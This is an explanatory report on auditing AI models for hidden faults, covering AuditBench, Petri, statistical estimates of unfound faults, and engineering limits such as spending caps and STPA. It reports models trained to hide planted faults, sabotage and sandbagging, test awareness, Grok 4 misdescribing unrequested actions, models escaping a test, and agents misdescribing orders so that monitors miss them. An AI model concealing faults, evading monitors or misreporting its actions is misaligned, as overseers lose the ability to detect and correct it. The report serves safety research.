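The best tool's 58.0% average hides large differences between models. On models trained with documents, it succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the tougher training. This implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The tool gets a model to continue pieces of text, which suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest quarter of the models, which were trained on conversations and received the tougher training against confession, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

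A company choosing a tool by its average score could therefore choose badly. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a fault would arise in a future commercial model, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways.

### How starting scenarios steer a search

The result from Petri, which Anthropic designed to automate audits, shows how a list can re-enter an audit indirectly. A person writes short *seed instructions*, each outlining a scenario to explore. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the target model, playing the user, inventing any tools and documents it needs, and adapting as the target responds. A judge model then picks out the most interesting conversations.

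For AuditBench, the researchers ran 106 of Petri's standard seed instructions on each target and gave the investigator the 50 conversations that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre. With these conversations, the investigator more often recognised models that defer to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 when it had only chat). But it less often recognised models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60 when it had only chat).

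Petri missed the behaviour because its standard scenarios mostly gave the target an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, and hardly any would have brought up animals. The investigator could still chat with the target as freely as before, but it missed the behaviour too, apparently because it relied on the material it was given. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them. Half used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which investigators working alone almost never raised.

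People may do the same. A red teamer who starts with earlier findings knows more but may explore less, and could benefit from working without them for the first hour.

### Why good tools often failed to help

When the researchers checked the tools separately, several produced useful evidence that the agent failed to turn into a correct answer. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could ask the target to continue a text, it never did. The helper models improved results by automatically making many varied attempts.

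A tool can also produce convincing but false evidence. The tool meant to make targets more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have. The agent noticed that the altered and unaltered replies differed, and pursued the false admissions.

In other cases the evidence was good but the agent misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. A tool that examined the model's internal workings pointed to programming problems and the format of their inputs and outputs, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Petri's summaries of the increasingly excitable model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent attributed this unfamiliar behaviour to sycophancy, a more familiar one. A human reading the same summaries might have made the same mistake.

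With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. But one of the tools with a helper had the model write the user's side of conversations, and the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

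### What planted faults cannot test

A harm in an auditing game is unanticipated only by the investigators, since somebody had to think of it to plant it. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench can be described in a short sentence, and several, such as flattery, were already well known. Real faults may be much rarer, or so strange that an investigator would not recognise them as faults. Deliberate training on one narrow behaviour also tends to leave traces that are easy to detect, whereas a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training might not. But the researchers trained their models not to disclose the planted behaviours, and an accidental fault might be easier to elicit.

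The scoring was generous as well. An investigator had ten guesses, with no penalty for getting nine wrong, and every model had something to find. A company checking its own model needs to know whether anything is wrong, and each false alarm takes up its engineers' time.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the output of an automated audit, and correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs. The automated audit's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three.

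Its notes on individual conversations were nearly always right, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. OpenAI's managers had a similar problem with ChatGPT's flattering update, when they gave good averages more weight than a few testers' unease.

Investigators do much worse when a model has learned to hide its fault. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. It classified one correctly and raised false alarms for all three harmless models. Once it could retrain the models, it classified two correctly. The investigators in both of these games knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for, and a fault of an unknown kind should be even harder to find.

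Results also depend on the investigator and its tools. AuditBench's agent ran on a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents become more capable. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating what share of real faults an audit would catch.

### Audits of released models

When Anthropic donated its auditing tool Petri, it said it had used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first published results, from October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with users who wanted to cause harm.

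Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and several newer models. Two auditor models each ran all 181 scenarios on every target model, and three judge models scored the conversations. Newer models generally behaved better than their predecessors. Grok 4, from xAI, stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when asked. The scores allow comparisons between models, but they depend on how many of the scenarios invite misbehaviour, so they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

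People wrote the scenarios. Anthropic advises those writing seed instructions to draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, and not to worry at first about whether an idea is plausible. Designers brainstorm in the same way before they build a product, but here the writers can also watch what the model does. Sometimes it does something they had not asked about. For example, the agent that runs hundreds of conversations in parallel surfaced what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in Claude 4, which was not an obvious thing to include in a list of risks.

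Many models now detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor, which together roughly halved how often Claude models mentioned being in a test. But in the more realistic versions, the opportunity to misbehave came later and was less obvious. Some models missed it, so a low score does not always mean that a model detected the opportunity and declined it.

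Such audits also did not prevent surprises at Anthropic, which was already using Petri when its models broke into real organisations during hacking tests in 2026.

### When the testers find nothing

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. Red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources. What a team finds can depend on its members, their instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. The report also cites research that questions whether red teaming gives reliable and repeatable results.

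AuditBench quantifies this warning. An agent that could only chat with the models failed to identify the planted fault in almost two-thirds of investigations, even with ten guesses. Every model had such a fault, so concluding from a failed investigation that the model had none would have been wrong every time. How much a longer run of clean tests can rule out is a statistical question that depends heavily on whether the tests resemble real use.

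A later experiment separates the difficulty of imagining a harm from the difficulty of producing it. After OpenAI's models escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) adapted Petri to look for the four kinds of misbehaviour involved. It gave an auditor model a general description of each kind and little or no information about the real incident. The auditor produced all four in a different target model, GLM 5.2.

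So once somebody had described the misbehaviour, an automated search could find it in a model that wasn't involved in the incident. But the number of attempts it took varied greatly among the four. With too few attempts, the same researchers could have searched for the right behaviour in a model capable of it and reported that it wasn't there.

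## Statistical theory: what clean tests say about unseen harms

Finding no failures in a million tests is stronger evidence of safety than finding none in ten. Statisticians can calculate how much stronger, and can use the faults found in testing to estimate how many were missed. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on how common a failure can be if no test has shown it. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind, and *capture-recapture* estimates how many kinds remain to be found.

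### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations, and testers try n conversations independently. Each goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three comes from asking how large p would have to be for a clean result to happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

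p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the public has 10 million conversations a day with the chatbot, the clean result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need 30 million clean tests.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make some of these effects look more common than they are. A small trial gives a high bound even when the drug is very safe.

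The tests must also be independent. If a company's 1,000 tests are 50 scenarios, each reworded 20 times, and the rewordings always pass or fail together, then n is 50 and the bound rises to 6%, or 600,000 failures a day.

A related question is how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model, one with a certain rate of harm and one with half that rate. A clean result lowers the odds of the worse hypothesis, but by an amount that depends heavily on how rare the harm is. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, Kaur's formula gives these results:

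| Rate of harm if the worse hypothesis is true | A clean result divides the odds of that hypothesis by |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 |

Kaur concludes that a modest benchmark can provide good evidence about common harms, so critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether go too far. Even a very large benchmark isn't enough for rare harms. A clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if the harm occurs less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000.

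Skilled red teaming can provide stronger evidence with fewer attempts. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction through clean prompts alone would take roughly 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur's success rates are hypothetical, and measured ones are less encouraging. AuditBench's agent found the planted fault in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. Even if such an agent never raised a false alarm, a failed investigation would cut the odds of a fault by only about a third.

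### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three treats every clean test alike, although a model that refused a dangerous request may have come close to answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to forecast failures that had not yet happened. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request might get 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the request's *elicitation probability*.

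Small probabilities add up. If people send 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. But much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests will usually contain worse ones. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assumed that the highest scores follow a pattern common in the statistics of extreme events:

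log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

In this equation, ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers fitted the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test, then predicted ψ for a much larger n.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by much more. But most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

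For most of these forecasts, the researchers measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses the same advice worded differently. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions when given different jobs and personalities. The average error of these forecasts was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

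A company could use such forecasts to repair a model before a rare failure reaches the public. But someone has to define a behaviour before measuring its probability, so the method applies to harms that people have imagined but not yet seen. Jones and colleagues also drew their test requests and simulated public use from the same source, and their attackers did not learn from refusals. The simulated use was at most about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas the public sends language models billions of requests a day.

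### The Good-Turing estimate

When testers have found some faults, they can use the rarest ones to estimate how much is left to discover. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If testers have n findings, and f₁ kinds of fault appear exactly once among them, then:

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

If 500 findings include 40 kinds seen only once, the estimated chance that the next finding is a new kind is 40/500, or 8%. This works because, when the 500 findings are shuffled, the last one is the first of its kind only if no other finding matches it, which is true of 40 of the 500. The 501st finding should be new about as often, provided it comes from the same source.

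The 8% is a share of findings, and most findings may take many tests to produce. If one test in 100 reveals a fault, a new kind of fault should turn up about once in every 1,250 tests.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies the method to *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Böhme compares the fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each path through the program's code corresponds to a species. The paths that only one input has taken provide most of the information about undiscovered paths.

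Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs, and 95 paths had occurred only once, so the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. A tester who watched only the time since the last new path would have wrongly concluded that new paths were becoming more likely, because that time was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours.

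No input crashed the program. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, the estimate is also an approximate upper bound on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. But it applies only to inputs this fuzzer could generate.

The fuzzer also built on inputs that had reached new code, which made its progress uneven. Ten minutes into the run, a related calculation predicted that it would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it had executed 83.3%. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Böhme and others later found that existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn from their results. Red teamers also learn from their results. If one gets past a safeguard by writing in Welsh, the others will try more languages, so they may make many discoveries soon after a quiet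 week.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers define a kind. A reviewer who sorts all 500 findings into ten broad categories may leave no category with exactly one finding, and the estimate then drops to zero although the model is no safer. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) describes one taxonomy that divides roughly 300,000 errors in mathematics problems into 15 to 20 categories. It notes that such published taxonomies give the final number of categories but don't show how that number grew. Researchers could measure this growth by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from the same failures and plotting the number of kinds in each.

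Researchers have also applied the Good-Turing estimate to other properties of language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it to estimate the chance that a new example was missing from a model's training data, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses it to estimate the number of different answers a model might give to a prompt. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses it to estimate how many theorems a model could state beyond those it has already stated, and notes that the estimate can vary greatly from sample to sample. This variation is a bigger problem for a red team with 40 one-off findings than for Böhme, who had 447.

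### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams of testers can do something similar with kinds of fault. If one team finds n₁ kinds, the other finds n₂, and m kinds appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first team finds 40 kinds and the second finds 30, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the kinds that exist, the total is 30 / 0.3 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves 42 unfound.

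An overlap of 12 makes this a rough estimate. The Chapman estimate, which corrects for small numbers, is (41 × 31 / 13) − 1, or about 97, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 129. That means about 7 to 71 kinds could remain undiscovered. Software engineers have long used the method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) sets a minimum of four inspectors for suitable estimates.

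Mistakes in matching the two lists can make the estimated total too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that in ecology, errors in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody recaptures. If the teams describe four of their 12 shared faults so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to eight and the estimated total rises to 150.

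Shared blind spots make the estimated total too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose there are 200 kinds of fault, but half appear only in conversations with children, which neither team thinks to try. The teams could find 40 and 30 of the other 100, with 12 found by both. They would estimate that 42 kinds remained unfound, when the true number was 142.

Even without a complete blind spot, two teams will tend to find the same easy faults. *STAR* (2024) warns that red teamers with a free choice may favour familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that their attacks often reflect their limited experience. More elaborate models, such as those that *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses to predict the total number of software bugs, allow some faults to be harder to find than others, but they can't account for faults in places where nobody looks.

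Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture by using it to estimate how many actions a set of AI agents had taken. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions and repeatedly shut down the components that forwarded two kinds of log, so both lost entries. Another record showed only the final state of the agents' environment and what the agents had sent out. A separate ledger kept the true count, so the estimates could be checked against it.

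The estimate's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of problems with their data, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to just under 90%. Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. A second red team may likewise add more if it works differently from the first.

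In simulations, Theodoro made the logs omit a fifth more of the actions that could not be inferred from the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 18.7% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. Theodoro could detect this error by checking the ledger, but a red team has no such record of a model's faults.

### When the assumptions fail

Each method extrapolates from what testers did and noticed, so each can fail under the same four conditions.

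| Condition | Rule of three | Good-Turing estimate | Capture-recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use the system in ways nobody tested | The bound doesn't cover the new uses | New kinds appear more often than the estimate implies | The total omits faults that only the new uses reveal |
| Attackers adapt | They repeat the rare request that works | They search for new kinds on purpose | They create new kinds after the count |
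| Testers share blind spots | Clean tests pile up in the safe areas | Kinds in the unsearched areas never appear even once | The overlap is too large and the total too low |
| Nobody would recognise the harm | Failures count as clean tests | The harm never becomes a finding | The harm appears on neither list |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical limits on what AI agents can accomplish in a given number of attempts, warns that audits don't test the assumptions behind such limits. Changing those assumptions can alter the limits substantially. Usually nothing in an audit's result reveals that an assumption is wrong.

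People can start using a product differently even if the product stays the same. A thousand clean tests based on ChatGPT conversations from early 2024 would have included too few requests for deeply personal advice to reflect later use, because such requests increased greatly over the next year.

When people attack a system, its failure rate no longer predicts how many failures will occur. A request that gets past a safeguard may be one in a million among ordinary conversations, but if somebody posts it online, thousands of people can copy it that afternoon. Attackers can also wait until a system passes an assessment before interfering with it, and Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment can rule this out.

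If testers recognise only a fraction r of the failures that occur in n tests, the rule of three's bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(r × n). With r at 10%, 1,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, or 300,000 failures a day in the earlier example. With r at zero, there is no bound. Someone checking the health-care algorithm's scores one patient at a time could have approved a thousand in a row without recognising the harm.

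Medical reviewers face the same difficulty when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. An AI company can estimate r by planting faults, but only for kinds of harm it has already thought of.

None of the three methods measures severity. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3% whether the failure is a rude reply or advice that could kill someone. The 42 unfound kinds of fault might all be trivial, or they might include a catastrophic one. Testers can repeat the calculations for severe faults alone, but they will usually have far fewer findings. If the two teams find no severe fault in common, m is zero and the capture-recapture formula yields no estimate.

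## Safety engineering: limiting damage whatever the cause

Testing misses some faults, and an estimate of how many remain doesn't show how much damage they will do. Engineers who design bridges, trains and chemical plants have the same problem, and part of their solution is to limit the damage a fault can do, whatever the fault is. This works because it is often easier to name unacceptable losses than every way they might happen. A company can't list every mistake an AI agent might make with its money, but it can decide that losing more than $2,000 in a week is unacceptable and set that as the weekly limit on the agent's card.

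In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) argues that engineers need safeguards that limit damage whatever the cause, because they rarely know the probability of every failure. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder whose calculations show that a new ship will almost certainly never sink, and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they saved. Hansson would install them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. That is a good reason to have some protection against unknown failures, but it doesn't settle how much, because the calculations for a ship that already has lifeboats may also be wrong.

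### Methods from older industries

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles from the safety engineering literature, several of which apply readily to AI.

The surest way to limit damage is to remove the hazard from the design. A builder who uses fireproof materials doesn't have to worry so much about keeping temperatures low. Similarly, a chatbot that answers questions about a shop's opening hours can't leak customers' records if it has no access to them, even when an attacker uses a trick that no tester tried. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers pay too little attention to this option. Where a system needs access to something dangerous, *limited permissions* restrict what it can do. An agent that looks up orders in a database doesn't need permission to delete them.

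*Safety margins* allow for errors in the designers' knowledge. With a safety factor of 2, engineers design a bridge to carry twice the heaviest load they expect. The extra strength covers heavy traffic, poor steel, mistakes in the theory and ways of failing that nobody knew about. If tests suggest that an agent is reliable on tasks of up to 40 steps, a company could likewise stop it at 20. But a margin requires a measurable quantity, and people may respond to the added safety by taking more risks. Hansson cites research in which drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later.

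A *fail-safe* system moves to a safe state when something goes wrong. The dead man's handle on a train stops it if the driver falls asleep. Similarly, an AI agent's access could expire every hour unless a person renewed it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish passive safeguards, which protect by being there, from active ones, which must first detect a problem. Expiring access is passive, while a monitor that cuts off an agent when it misbehaves is active and so works only for misbehaviour it can recognise. Passive safeguards require less foresight, but they restrict designers more and aren't always feasible.

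Designers also have to know which state is safe. Stopping is safe for an agent that buys stationery, but not for one that controls a patient's ventilator. In 2024 a faulty update to a security program stopped computers around the world. Kroll and colleagues note that this disrupted transport and financial markets.

*Staged release* would probably have contained that failure, because the computers stopped at once and a trial on a few of them would have revealed the fault. Suppose a company sends an update to 1% of its 10 million users, and the update harms one user in 10,000. It harms about 10 people instead of 1,000 before the company can withdraw it. *Reversible actions* protect in a similar way within a single task, as when an agent moves files to a folder for a month instead of deleting them immediately. Both methods rely on somebody noticing the harm in time. OpenAI first tried its flattering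 update on a small group, but the group liked it, so the trial did not prevent the wider release.

### A purchasing agent with a company card

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a card for buying office supplies. It could write a list of forbidden purchases, such as alcohol, gift cards and weapons. It could also set three limits that don't mention any product: a cap of $2,000 a week, a requirement to buy only from sellers who accept cancellations within 24 hours, and human approval for any order above $300. The table shows how each safeguard would work against failures the company had not foreseen.

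| Failure | Forbidden list | Weekly cap | Cancellation window | Approval above $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software error makes the agent order the same $80 toner 400 times, for $32,000 | No effect | Stops it after 25 orders | Recovers the money if someone notices within a day | No effect, because each order is small |
| The agent confuses packs with cases and orders $1,900 of paper | No effect | No effect | Recovers the money if someone notices within a day | A person sees the order first |
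| A fraudster gets the agent to pay false invoices of $250 each | No effect | Limits the loss to $2,000 a week | No effect, because the fraudster won't give refunds | No effect |
| The agent buys $200 of cheap phone chargers that later catch fire | No effect | No effect | Helps only if someone spots the danger within a day | No effect |
| The agent sends employees' home addresses to a supplier | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

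The forbidden list does badly here partly because the table contains only failures that nobody listed. It would block a $50 gift card, which the other three would let through. A company can sensibly use all four.

One limit can also prevent harm that another misses. To finish its task, an agent might split a $900 order into three $300 orders, none of which needs approval, but the weekly cap still counts all three. The financial limits don't help much when the harm has little to do with price, as with the chargers and the addresses. The company could prevent the leak by never giving the agent home addresses. It could reduce the danger of fire by letting the agent buy electrical goods only from approved suppliers, but somebody would first have to realize that electrical goods can be dangerous.

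Companies already sell products of this kind. In August 2026 Mercury, a financial technology company, launched cards for AI agents. A person must create each card, and the agent cannot raise its own limit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. Google's Agent Payments Protocol stores a customer's instructions in a signed record, which can include a price limit, preferred sellers and whether the purchase must be refundable, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains. This record helps to settle afterwards whether an agent had permission to buy something, which matters because an agent can make unauthorized purchases while staying within its spending limit, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) discusses.

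A cap can limit the damage in cases like the one reported in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), which comes from a study by Google and its security company Mandiant. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A financial company's agent was correcting anomalies in the company's accounts when it met a corrupted entry and a formatting tool failed. Nobody had attacked the agent, but it kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour.

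Each request cost about $3.30, so a $1,000 cap would have stopped the agent after roughly 300 requests, or a little over a minute at a steady pace. The cap would have worked even if nobody had foreseen corrupted entries or faulty formatting tools. But the agent also disrupted live business transactions, and it could write to the company's billing databases. A single $3.30 request could put a wrong entry there and do a lot of damage within a minute, before spending reached the cap.

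### From losses to constraints

The purchasing example started with limits that came easily to mind. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a more systematic way to find such limits, called *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). She treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a system fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

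Analysts begin with losses, which can be anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the purchasing agent, losses might include wasted money, an injured employee or exposed private information. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to these losses. One hazard is that the agent has committed the company to more spending than it can cancel or afford. Analysts leave the cause out of this description so that it covers software errors, fraud and badly worded instructions. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, because people can't easily see what is missing from a longer list.

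A hazard can be restated as a constraint. Here, the agent's commitments must stay within what the company can cancel or afford. A second constraint is that if commitments exceed that limit, the company must find out and stop further orders. Neither constraint specifies a technical solution, so designers can choose a cap, a delay or something better.

In the second step, analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The finance manager controls the agent, the agent places orders with suppliers, and the manager sees a summary of the orders. This diagram can expose a flaw. If the summary arrives once a week, the manager has the authority to stop a runaway agent but won't know in time to use it.

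The third step examines each instruction for ways it could cause a hazard. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four, and each leads to a more specific constraint. Applied to the manager's power to freeze the card, they might look like this:

| How the instruction can be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent repeats an order all night and the card stays active | Someone, or an automatic rule, must freeze the card when orders repeat |
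| Giving it causes the hazard | The manager freezes the card while the agent is replacing an empty first-aid kit | Staff must have another way to buy urgent supplies |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The manager freezes the card after the cancellation window has closed | The freeze must come within an hour of the first warning |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The manager reactivates the card before anyone has fixed the error | The card must stay frozen until someone finds the cause |

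Finally, analysts work out why each of these might happen. The manager may act too late because the warning went to a colleague on holiday, or because the manager believed the agent was switched off at weekends. This step does require analysts to imagine causes, and they will miss some. But they have already written the constraints by then, and a cap on the card also works for the causes they missed.

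### Accidents in which every part works

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce accidents nobody foresaw, however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

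Leveson and Thomas describe a harmless example. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries and turned off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. The devices had worked as designed, but the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

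The purchasing agent could have a similar accident. A manager notices a duplicate order for paper and cancels it within the cancellation window. The agent, which has instructions to keep the cupboard full, finds that the paper isn't coming and orders more, and the manager cancels that too. The agent and the cancellation window both work correctly, but together they produce an endless series of orders that neither would have produced alone.

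Safeguards can cause accidents. Aircraft software prevents pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, where it would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a runway so wet that the wheels slid instead of spinning normally. The software did not detect that the plane had landed, so the pilots could not use reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

Perrow's argument is a reason to prefer simple limits to elaborate ones, and delays to instant action, since a delay loosens the coupling. It is harder to accept as a general law. It predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents but not how often, so even decades without one would not refute it. Research on "high-reliability organizations" has found that some organizations manage dangerous technology well for long periods, and Kroll and colleagues attribute this to habits such as investigating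 small irregularities. If they are right that people ignored known hazards before many famous disasters, those disasters are poor examples of unforeseeable accidents.

### The arithmetic of layers

If any single safeguard can fail, the obvious response is to use several. Suppose a company has three layers of defence, each of which misses 10% of harmful orders. If the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the next no more likely, the share that gets past all three is:

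0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Only 1 harmful order in 1,000 gets through. Now suppose that all three layers (a filter, an AI monitor and a person who reads a summary) rely on the agent's own description of what it is buying. If the agent misdescribes 20 of 1,000 harmful orders so badly that no layer could recognise them, all 20 get through.

Each layer still misses 100 of the 1,000 orders, including those 20. It misses 80 of the other 980, or about 8.2%, so only about 0.5 of those 980 get past all three layers. In total, about 20.5 orders get through, roughly 20 times as many as the simple multiplication gives. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still score 90%. A fourth layer that read the same description would also miss all 20. A layer that checked the seller's invoice and caught half of them would cut the total to about 10, even if it caught nothing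 else.

In practice, layers of protection often share a weakness. Leveson and Thomas recount that the manufacturer of an aircraft battery expected a certain malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke in such an emergency, but in one incident the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so both layers failed for the same reason.

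Layers of defence can also start out independent and become less so over time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI company might control a coding agent that its own engineers use. In the paper's model, one group sets the agent's permissions, the rules for human review and the alarm thresholds. If that group is under pressure to speed up work, it may grant exceptions, turn off alarms that rarely find anything and leave the number of reviewers unchanged as the agent writes more code. Each decision seems reasonable, but the same pressure weakens all three defences.

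### Early applications to AI

Carlucci and colleagues based their imaginary company on documents that real companies have published. They used STPA together with two related methods, one for finding gaps in a written plan and one for finding ways that ordinary work can erode a good design. One unsafe instruction they identified is a shutdown order that arrives too late. Companies say much of their monitoring happens after an agent has finished a session, and one published delay is 30 minutes. An agent working at the accounting agent's pace could make 7,500 requests in that time.

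Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published plans name someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. They had no data from inside a company, so they could not confirm that any of these problems occurs, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have listed different hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, similarly found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

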